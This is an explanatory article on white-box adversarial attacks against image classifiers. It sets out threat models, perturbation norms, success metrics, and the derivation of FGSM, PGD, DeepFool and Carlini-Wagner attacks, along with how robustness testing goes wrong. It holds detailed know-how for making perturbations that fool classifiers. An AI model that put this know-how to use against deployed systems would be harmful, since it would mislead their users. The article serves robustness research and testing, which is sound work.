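# White-box adversarial examples against image classifiers: deriving perturbations, adding them to other images, and where the method fails

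## The classifier, the attacker's access and the terms of an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns the name of an object. An attack on one typically makes a small change to a great many pixel values, and people can still recognise what the picture shows. Attacking a model after it has been trained is called evasion. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning and is a separate subject. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies both. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,354 papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024.

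The most powerful form of evasion requires white-box access, where the attacker can read the model's parameters and use them to calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel value. This often lets the attacker choose which object the classifier reports. Some of the resulting patterns work on a single picture, while others work on most pictures the attacker adds them to.

### From pixels to a label

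A digital picture is an array of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; open copy 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels, so each digit was a list of 784 values. They divided these values by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for research models, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

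A classifier is a function from such a list to a label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 comparison of attacks and defences, writes it as C(x), where x is the image and the result is one of L classes. In a neural network, layers of arithmetic with parameters set by training turn the pixel values into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The label is the class with the highest probability.

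Suppose that a model with three classes gives a photograph logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for ostrich. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the label is "dog". The probabilities always add up to 1 over the model's classes, so a plain classifier cannot output "none of these", and even an image of pure static gets a label. A high probability does not show that the label is right. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, report that attacked models generally give their wrong answers with high confidence.

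### Loss, gradient and the difference between training and attacking

To change the output deliberately, an attacker needs a measure of how far it is from a goal, called the loss. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of a given class. In the example above, the loss for "dog" is 0.17 and the loss for "ostrich" is 3.17. An attacker who wants any wrong answer tries to raise the "dog" loss, while one who wants "ostrich" tries to lower the "ostrich" loss. The attacker uses the loss as a guide because it changes a little with every pixel, whereas the label stays the same under almost every tiny change to the picture and then switches abruptly.

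The input gradient has one entry for each pixel value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss changes when that value changes slightly. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the gradient of the score is the list of weights, which is the same for every image, as Biggio and colleagues point out. For a neural network, the gradient depends on the image. Software computes it with the chain rule, working backwards from the loss through each layer to the pixels, and one backward pass produces all 150,528 entries.

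Training relies on the same machinery. The developer holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss; the attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture. In notation close to that of Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, the two problems are:

- training: choose parameters w to minimise L(D, w), the loss on the training data D;
- attacking: choose an image x′ to maximise A(x′), the attacker's objective, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, a cap on the distance from the original image x.

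The attacker can choose the objective A. Biggio and Roli use a difference of scores. If any wrong label will do, A is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class. If the attacker wants a particular label, A is the score of that class minus the highest score among the others. With the logits above, A starts at 2 − 4 = −2 for any error and at 1 − 4 = −3 for an ostrich. In both cases, the classifier gives a label the attacker wants once A passes zero.

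### What white-box access includes

An attacker needs the model's architecture (the operations it performs and their order) and its parameters (the numbers those operations use). With both, the attacker can reproduce the model on another computer, run any image through it and compute gradients.

A deployed system usually resizes or crops a photograph and rescales its values before the network receives it. An attacker who leaves these steps out will compute a change that fits the processed image, and that change may not survive the processing if it is added to the original file. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) accordingly assigns gradient-based attacks to an adversary with perfect knowledge of the whole target pipeline.

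White-box access also covers any defence the developer has added, such as a filter that smooths the image or a detector that rejects suspicious images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, calls it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret. It allows a defender to keep some limited information secret, provided that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

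Definitions of white-box access differ on whether the attacker must know the training data. Vassilev and colleagues include it, as do Biggio and Roli, and an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data falls into NIST's intermediate "gray-box" category. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, require only complete knowledge of the gradients and parameters. Their definition is more useful for image classifiers, because the input gradient can be computed from the trained parameters and the image, without the training data. It matters which definition a test report follows, since a "gray-box" result in NIST's sense may come from an attacker with access to every gradient.

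At the other extreme, an attacker with query-only, or black-box, access can only submit images and read the outputs. If the service returns probabilities or logits, score-based attacks can follow small changes in them. If it returns only the label, the attacker must use decision-based attacks, which search along the boundary where the label changes. Estimating a single gradient by changing each value of a 224×224 colour image in turn and measuring the effect on the score would take 150,528 queries. Better methods need far fewer, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent ones typically use fewer than 1,000. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a similar model and try it on the target.

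An attacker with "no knowledge" of a classifier still knows something about it. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that it learned from pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

### Who has it

Developers have white-box access to their own models and use it mainly for testing. A white-box attacker can do everything a query-only attacker can and more, so a model that withstands every white-box attack within some limit also withstands every query-only attack within that limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* makes this argument and adds that withstanding query-only attacks does not imply withstanding white-box ones. One failed white-box attack, however, does not show that a model is robust. In their 2013 experiments, Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks appeared much harder to evade than other classifiers. They traced the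 difference to flat regions where the gradient was close to zero and their procedure stalled. When they added a term that drew the search towards typical examples of the other class, the attack succeeded against the networks far more often.

Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has the same access as its developer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says white-box evaluation became the most common kind in robustness research because models and defences were released openly.

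*Divided We Fall* (2025), a paper on defences, says that real-world adversaries cannot obtain white-box access, so the setting suits research and testing. This is mostly true of closed commercial services, and Morimoto and colleagues note that many of them keep their code and architecture undisclosed. It is too strong as a general claim, because a company that builds a product on a public model and leaves the weights unchanged gives every attacker access to the parameters, even if it does not disclose this. The few documented cases suggest that real attackers often do not use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe an examination of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. It found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

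### Choosing the goal and the number of images

A claim that an attack succeeded on 90% of images means very little unless the reader knows what counted as success and what the attacker was allowed to do.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, C(x′) ≠ y, where y is the true class. A targeted attack aims for a label the attacker chose, C(x′) = y*, and so can make a classifier report a specific object that is not there. Morimoto and colleagues note that targeted attacks are usually harder, because the attacker must raise one particular score above all the others. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so resistance to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim for a defender, as *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) states explicitly. In some older security papers, "targeted" describes an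 attack on a particular user or sample, so Biggio and Roli use "error-specific" and "error-generic" for what most of the vision literature calls targeted and untargeted.

The attacker also decides how many images the perturbation has to work on. An image-specific perturbation only needs to work on one image, so the attacker computes a new one for each image. A universal perturbation is a single array that changes the prediction for most images when added to them. Akhtar and colleagues describe an intermediate "label universal" attack, which aims to work on all images of one class, such as all photographs of dogs.

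### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation δ is the array of changes added to the image x, so x′ = x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed. Most work on images uses one of two norms.

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Within that L∞ budget, the L2 norm is largest when all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image move by the full 8/255. It is then (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2 with values scaled from 0 to 1.

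The converse is false. An attacker with an L2 budget of 12.2 can spread it thinly over the whole picture or use nearly all of it to turn a black square of 7×7 pixels white, which changes 147 values by 1 each and so has an L2 norm of √147, or about 12.1. The two budgets therefore allow very different pictures even where their numbers match, and a result under one norm does not carry over to the other. An L2 budget of 3, spread evenly over the same image, changes each value by about 2 steps.

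Some papers use the L1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes. Biggio and colleagues allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels on their 784-pixel digits, enough to change every pixel by about 6 levels or to switch about 19 pixels between black and white. Biggio and Roli write that an L1 limit typically produces a scattering of strongly changed pixels, like salt and pepper, while L2 and L∞ limits produce slight changes everywhere. The norm does not measure whether people can see any of these changes.

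Besides staying within the budget, the perturbed result must be a valid image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) states this as a box constraint: 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every value i. A pixel value already at 3 out of 255 can drop by at most 3, whatever the budget. Limits on individual pixels can also confine an attack to part of a picture. If a pixel's upper and lower limits both equal its original value, the attacker cannot change it. An adversarial patch is an extreme case that leaves most of the image unchanged and sets no budget for changes inside its own area.

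Perturbation budgets are often applied at the wrong scale. A model's preprocessing often divides each value by a standard deviation, say 0.225, so a budget of 8/255 on the original image corresponds to about 0.14 after preprocessing. Someone who applies 8/255 after that step is running a much weaker attack than the one they will report.

A researcher can also set no budget and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The result is then an average distance instead of a success rate. Biggio and Roli regard the smallest perturbation as a good measure of a model's sensitivity but a poor measure of its security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop just across the decision boundary, where a slight adjustment of the model would undo the attack. They recommend testing at a series of increasing budgets and plotting the results as a curve. Their example is the vision system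 of the iCub humanoid robot, which sorts objects into 28 kinds. A defence that rejected unusual inputs helped against small perturbations but not against larger ones, so a test at a single small budget would have made the defence seem secure.

### Counting successes

Three measures recur. The targeted success rate is the share of perturbed images to which the model assigns the target label. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whatever it changes to. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

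An invented example shows how much measures of an attack's success can differ. None of its 1,000 pictures shows the target class, and the model gives none of them the target label before the attack. It classifies 800 correctly. After the attack, it gives 600 pictures the target label and 250 some other new label, and all 850 new labels are wrong. The remaining 150 pictures keep their original labels, of which 100 are right and 50 are wrong.

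| Measure | What it counts | Pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success rate | labelled as the target | 600 | 60% |
| Fooling rate | label changed | 850 | 85% |
| Fooling rate as Akhtar and colleagues define it | label wrong | 900 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | label still right | 100 | 10% |

The third row is included because "fooling rate" has no fixed meaning. Akhtar and colleagues define it as the percentage of adversarial images with an incorrect prediction. By that definition, the model in the example has a fooling rate of 20% before any pixel is changed. Counting changes in the predicted label avoids this problem. Robust accuracy also has a weakness, because it depends on the attack. It is usually higher against an attacker who insists on one target label than against one who accepts any error, so the figure of 10% would overstate the model's robustness.

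### The discoveries of 2013

Evasion is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to 1988, and Biggio and Roli begin their history of the field in 2004, when researchers showed that spammers could get past linear filters by changing a few well-chosen words. Many people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. As late as 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive strategy had worked on 0.025% of the files. They attributed this robustness to the detector's nonlinearity.

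That explanation was overturned within the year, when Biggio and colleagues, now including Šrndić and Laskov, replaced hand-made tricks with the gradient of the classifier's score. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, they changed a "3" step by step until a simple linear classifier labeled it a "7", though it looked only slightly like one. On PDF files, where the attacker could add content but not remove it, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Nonlinear classifiers were harder to evade but also vulnerable. An attacker who lacked the model and trained a copy on only 100 samples did nearly as well as one who had it.

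Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks learn from images. They looked for the smallest change, in L2 norm, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see substantial changes to the background or to the shape of the object. The changes they found were almost invisible. In the paper's best-known figure, AlexNet, the network that had set off the boom in deep learning for vision a year earlier, labels a set of different photographs "ostrich" after each is given its own small perturbation. The average distortion was 0.006508. If this is a root-mean-square change on a scale from 0 to 1, it is less than 2 steps out of 255 per value. Other experiments in the paper used other networks and labels.

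The paper gave adversarial examples their name. It first appeared on 21 December 2013 and was revised the following February, so many later works date the discovery to 2014. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out, in summarizing the paper's findings, that shallow softmax models were vulnerable too. These models have a single layer of weights between the pixels and the logits, so the result counts against blaming depth for the problem.

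## Deriving a perturbation for a single image

Szegedy and colleagues computed their "ostrich" perturbations with a general-purpose optimisation routine that took many passes through the network for each image. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* showed that one gradient and one step are often enough to make a classifier give a wrong label. This attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), comes from treating the loss as linear. Projected gradient descent, the attack that testers now use most, repeats the step, recomputing the gradient each time.

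### One step from a linear approximation

Close to any point, a smooth function is nearly flat, in the sense that a plane approximates it well. If L(x) is the loss for the current label and g is its input gradient, then for a small perturbation δ

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants g·δ to be as large as possible while no entry of δ exceeds ε in size. An L∞ budget limits each entry separately, so the attacker can choose each one without regard to the others. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the pixel contributes ε|gᵢ|, and no allowed value contributes more. The best step is therefore

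δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). A pixel value with a tiny gradient moves just as far as one with a huge gradient, because the attacker saves nothing by using less of its allowance.

An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes to all pixels, so the attacker should change a pixel more where the gradient is larger. The best step is then ε·g/‖g‖₂, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the Fast Gradient L2 method. The survey also lists a Fast Gradient L∞ method, which divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry instead. This step stays within an L∞ budget, but only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full ε, so under the linear approximation it can never do better than the sign step.

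The best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* starts with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding the signed gradient with ε = 0.007 changes the label to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. GoogLeNet rescales pixel values, and 0.007 on its scale corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, about 1 step out of 255. GoogLeNet labels the sign pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern is not a hidden picture of a gibbon. The step was chosen to raise the loss for "panda", without targeting "gibbon" or any other class.

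The paper also measured error rates over whole test sets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 caused a shallow softmax classifier to misclassify 99.9% of images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is about 64 steps out of 255 and easy to see, but the paper argues that people can still read the digits without difficulty because MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink". On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε = 0.1 on rescaled images gave an error rate of 87.15%.

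### A classifier with four pixels

A very small example shows where the effect comes from. Suppose a classifier receives only four pixel values, and its score for the wanted class minus its score for the current class is w·x + b, with w = (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, −0.4) and b = −0.15. If every pixel is 0.5, the score is

0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.4) − 0.15 = −0.05,

so the current class wins narrowly. The gradient of this score is w itself. With ε = 0.04, about 10 steps out of 255, the signed step is (+0.04, −0.04, +0.04, −0.04). It adds 0.04 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.04 × 1.4 = 0.056, which takes the score to +0.006 and flips the label. If the attacker divides the gradient by its largest entry instead, the changes are (+0.024, −0.016, +0.04, −0.032). These add only 0.0432, and the label stays where it was.

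If the attacker picks the four signs at random, the expected change in the score is 0, and the standard deviation is 0.04 × √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.16), or about 0.029. Only the fully aligned pattern, out of 16 possible sign patterns, flips the label, because getting even the least important pixel's sign wrong reduces the gain to 0.04, which is not enough.

With four pixels, the aligned gain is only about twice the standard deviation of the random gain, but this ratio grows as pixels are added. If n pixels have an average absolute weight of m, the aligned gain is εmn, which is proportional to n. Random contributions mostly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only with √n; it is ε times the root-mean-square weight times √n. Repeating the four weights 37,632 times fills a 224×224 colour image. The aligned gain becomes 37,632 times larger, about 2,107, while the standard deviation of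 the random gain becomes only 194 times larger, about 5.7, which makes the ratio about 370. Scaling all the weights down by the same factor would not change this ratio.

Zhang and Li's *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives an intermediate case with ten inputs and weights of +1 or −1. Adding 0.5 to the inputs with positive weights and subtracting 0.5 from the others raises the score from −3 to +2 and the probability of the class from 5% to 88%.

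The same arithmetic explains why random noise rarely changes a photograph's label, and why training a classifier to tolerate such noise gives it little protection against adversarial perturbations. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a maxout network trained on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, close to the 89.4% for a network trained normally. Training on FGSM images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

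### Where the linear argument falls short

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. When the researchers moved a digit along the FGSM direction, a maxout network's logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. They also tested a radial-basis-function network, whose units respond strongly only near learned reference points. FGSM still made it misclassify 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

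A larger image, however, is easier to attack only if the score before the attack grows more slowly than the sum of the absolute weights. Both are sums over the same pixels, so they can grow at the same rate. Repeating the four-pixel classifier 37,632 times, bias included, changes its starting score from −0.05 to about −1,882, but the smallest ε that flips the label is still 0.05/1.4, or about 0.036. The linear argument does not show that training produces classifiers whose starting scores grow more slowly.

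Experiments also provide evidence against the assumption of linearity. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and its slope changes at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced a way to find every border along a straight line between two images. If the linear explanation were strictly true, a photograph and its FGSM copy would lie in the same region. But the line between them crossed many borders, and for normally trained networks it typically crossed more than a line in a random direction did, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one comparison.

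The explanation could still hold if the gradient stayed roughly the same from region to region. But Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradients along the line differed from the one at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, so they were more linear than ordinary networks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that too much linearity makes networks vulnerable to attack.

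The networks in the experiment were small and trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and FGSM did change the labels of the images. The method can succeed even when it predicts the loss poorly, as long as the gradients along the path agree on balance with the first one. So the linear argument explains how tiny changes to many pixels can add up, and it justifies the sign step as a first guess, but it is much weaker at explaining why trained networks are vulnerable at all. Because the gradient soon changes along the path, an attacker should recompute it after a short step.

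### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual way to test a classifier under an L∞ budget, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes the version with random restarts as the standard reference attack. For an untargeted attack it runs as follows:

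1. Choose a starting perturbation δ. Mądry and colleagues draw it at random from within the budget, while the simplest version starts from zero.
2. Run x + δ through the model and compute the input gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Add α · sign(gradient) to δ, where the step size α is usually a fraction of ε.
4. Project δ back into the budget by setting every entry above ε to ε and every entry below −ε to −ε.
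5. Clip x + δ so that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.
6. Go back to step 2 until the label changes or the allotted steps run out.
7. If the label has not changed, restart from a new random δ. The attack succeeds on the image if any run succeeds.

Steps 2 to 4 fit on one line, with P for the projection:

δ ← P(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ))).

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel that began at 100 and is now at 107 would move to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. A pixel that began at 3 and is now at 1 would move to −1, which is within its budget but not a valid value, so clipping sets it to 0. Under an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient divided by its L2 norm, and projects by scaling δ down to norm ε whenever its norm exceeds ε. Clipping afterwards cannot make the perturbation exceed the budget, because the original pixel values are valid and clipping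 only moves the altered ones towards them.

The projection sets the constraint on the attack, and changing it gives a different problem. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the projection so that every step ends at least a set distance from the original image, and lowers the loss for the correct label instead of raising it. The resulting images look like coloured noise, but the model still gives them the original label with a confidence of about 1.

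Without a random start, PGD would follow the same path every time, and running it again would add nothing. To test how much the start affects the result, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, typically about as far apart as two random points within the budget, yet the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. In such runs, the loss rose fairly steadily and soon levelled off. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better perturbations than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. There is also little reason to rely on the conjecture where a model's gradients are misleading, as in the flat regions that stalled the attack by Biggio and colleagues in 2013.

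The effect of extra steps and restarts is clearest on models that resist the first attempt. The table gives the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for two networks they had trained on PGD examples. The figures show how the attacks differ, but not what current defences can do, because the models date from 2017.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
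| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

A tester who used only FGSM would have overstated the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. On MNIST, increasing the runs from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy more than increasing the steps from 40 to 100. The MNIST step size was 0.01, so 40 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.4. A pixel that started at one edge of the budget could not reach the other edge, 0.6 away, even if every step went in that direction. Testers therefore have to choose the number of steps and the step size together.

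Results tables often include a row marked "CW", which can mean two different attacks. In the paper by Mądry and colleagues, it means PGD with the loss from the Carlini–Wagner attack, under the same fixed budget. Elsewhere it means the Carlini–Wagner attack itself, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

PGD can also fail because the tester set it up badly, and simple comparisons reveal many such failures. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence whose developers tested it only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker with any budget above 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier must then give them all the same label, so it can be right on only one class. The reported 70% accuracy therefore means that the attack was too weak.

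*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compares FGSM and PGD with Frank–Wolfe methods, which avoid projection by finding the best point in the allowed set under the linear approximation and moving part of the way towards it. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the paper reports that FGSM reduced accuracy to 22.58% at a budget of 8/255, while ten steps of PGD left it at 97.28% at every budget from 8/255 to 64/255. The PGD result is suspect because one full-length step of PGD from a zero perturbation is FGSM, so a properly tuned PGD attack should not do far worse. The most likely explanation is that PGD hardly changed the pixels. The Frank–Wolfe attacks also left accuracy near 97%, so their small lead over PGD on this model is not evidence that they are stronger.

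### Looking for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD work within a budget, while minimum-size attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

There is no formula for the solution when C is a neural network. The methods differ in how they handle the first condition, since the label itself has no useful gradient.

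Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimisation routine that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. They replaced the condition on the label with a second term in the quantity to be minimised:

minimise c‖δ‖₂ + L(x + δ, chosen label), with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

The number c sets how heavily a larger perturbation is penalised. If c is too high, the optimiser keeps δ so small that the label does not change, while too low a value changes the label with a larger δ than necessary. The attacker therefore has to solve the problem for several values of c and keep the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that the method found adversarial examples reliably but needed too much computation for use inside a training loop.

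DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, uses geometry instead. If the classifier were linear, the boundary between two classes would be a flat surface, and the shortest way to it would be a straight line at right angles. With f for the score that changes sign at the boundary, *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) gives the step as

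δ = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

In the four-pixel example, f is −0.05 and ‖w‖₂² is 0.54, so the step is about 0.093 × w, or (+0.028, −0.019, +0.046, −0.037). Its L2 norm is 0.068, against 0.08 for the signed step. However, it changes one pixel by 0.046, which exceeds the L∞ budget of 0.04, so the smallest step in L2 is not the smallest in L∞.

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so DeepFool takes the step, computes a new gradient and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it steps toward whichever boundary appears closest. DeepFool typically needs fewer than ten iterations, according to the Rydberg paper. A point exactly on the boundary may still have its old label, so the attack goes slightly further. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) uses an overshoot of 0.02, which would make the four-pixel step 2% longer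 and bring the score to +0.001. According to *QShield* (2026), FGSM typically produces a larger perturbation than DeepFool, so DeepFool is more useful for measuring how small a perturbation can change a label.

DeepFool is fast because it trusts the linear approximation at every step. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches more thoroughly. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) states its objective as

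minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ).

Here f measures how far the model is from making the desired mistake. For an untargeted attack, it can be the logit of the current class minus the highest logit among the others, with a floor of −κ. It reaches that floor when another class's logit exceeds the current one's by κ, or equals it if κ is 0, so a larger κ favours mistakes with a wider margin. The widely used L2 version squares the norm and searches over c. It writes each pixel value as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and optimises v, which keeps the value between 0 and 1 without clipping.

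In the four-pixel example, with a squared L2 norm and κ = 0, the attacker minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0.05 − w·δ, 0). At c = 0.1, the best δ adds only 0.027 to the score and the label stays the same. Once c reaches about 0.185, the best δ takes the score exactly to zero and is the same perturbation that DeepFool found. The extra search therefore doesn't improve on DeepFool for a linear classifier. It can do so when the boundary is curved, because DeepFool may move towards a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest, but the attacker has to run a full optimisation for every value of c. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular data, attributes the attack's effectiveness, even against models that withstand other attacks, to the combined objective.

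*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, a later method meant to keep most of DeepFool's speed. FAB can restart from random points near the original image. It places them at half the distance of the best adversarial example found so far, so the restarts move closer to the image as the attack finds better examples. Each iteration also includes a step back, and uses two forward passes through the network and one backward pass.

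### Smallest change or strongest attack

A fixed-budget attack is the natural choice when the budget is already specified. If a developer claims 60% robust accuracy at 8/255, a tester can refute the claim with PGD at that budget without knowing whether 3/255 would have been enough. Fixed budgets also suit adversarial training, where the developer needs to generate a damaging example for every image with a predictable amount of computation. They also avoid Biggio and Roli's objection to judging security by the smallest perturbation.

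Minimum-size attacks are more useful when nobody knows which budget matters, or when the tester wants to compare models over a range of budgets. One run gives a distance for each image, and the share of images with a distance above ε is the estimated robust accuracy at ε. The tester can therefore plot robust accuracy against ε without running a separate attack at each budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, stress that each distance is an upper limit, because a better attack might find a smaller perturbation. The curve can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, as a PGD result can.

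The curve of accuracy against perturbation budget matters more here than the average distance. Suppose a change of 3/255 is needed to fool model A on every image, while model B is fooled by 1/255 on half the images and 7/255 on the rest. B has the larger average distance, 4/255 against 3/255. But when the budget rises from 2/255 to 4/255, A's accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, while B's stays at 50%.

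Such reversals are common among real defences. When Scionis and colleagues changed the budget from the value used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under the L2 norm. All ten ImageNet models in their comparison shifted by at least two places under L∞. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses measurements from a short attack to identify models that will do badly when the budget grows.

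### What has become cheaper since 2025

Thorough testing with PGD takes a lot of computation. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that researchers have long recommended at least 1,000 iterations per image. They estimate that one such test on ImageNet takes as many passes through the network as training a model for 100 rounds. Much of this computation is unnecessary. With ε = 4/255 and steps of 1/255, PGD needed a median of three iterations to fool an undefended ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier. Three steps can change a pixel value by at most 3/255. Yet the standard PGD implementations in three popular software libraries did not check for success along the way, so they ran every iteration.

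The remaining wasted computation is on images for which PGD cannot fool the classifier. Because the step size is fixed, the perturbation often reaches the edge of the budget and then alternates between the same two points. Doldo and colleagues store a hash of each perturbation and stop the attack when one recurs. The same point gives the same gradient and next step, so the attack would otherwise repeat the cycle forever. Stopping at the first repeat gives exactly the same estimate of robust accuracy as running all the iterations, with up to 96% fewer computations, depending on the model. If no cycle appears, the check adds almost no computation. The estimates are guaranteed to match only if the model is deterministic and the attack doesn't use momentum, because otherwise the same point can lead to a different next step.

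Papers disagree about whether PGD with a fixed step size is good enough. Auto-PGD, a variant from 2020, adjusts the step size during the attack and adds momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains that this helps the attack escape cycles and leaves the number of iterations as the only setting to choose. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also says that PGD tests with a fixed step and a single loss often give unreliable results. But Doldo and colleagues found that Auto-PGD often did no better than the fixed-step version, and sometimes did worse. On ImageNet, plain PGD typically came within one percentage point of AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind RobustBench's ranking. Their comparison used models that had been trained to be robust and were already on RobustBench, so it is weak evidence about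 new defences whose gradients may mislead the attack. It still supports their advice to run plain PGD first and use slower attacks only on the images that the model still classifies correctly.

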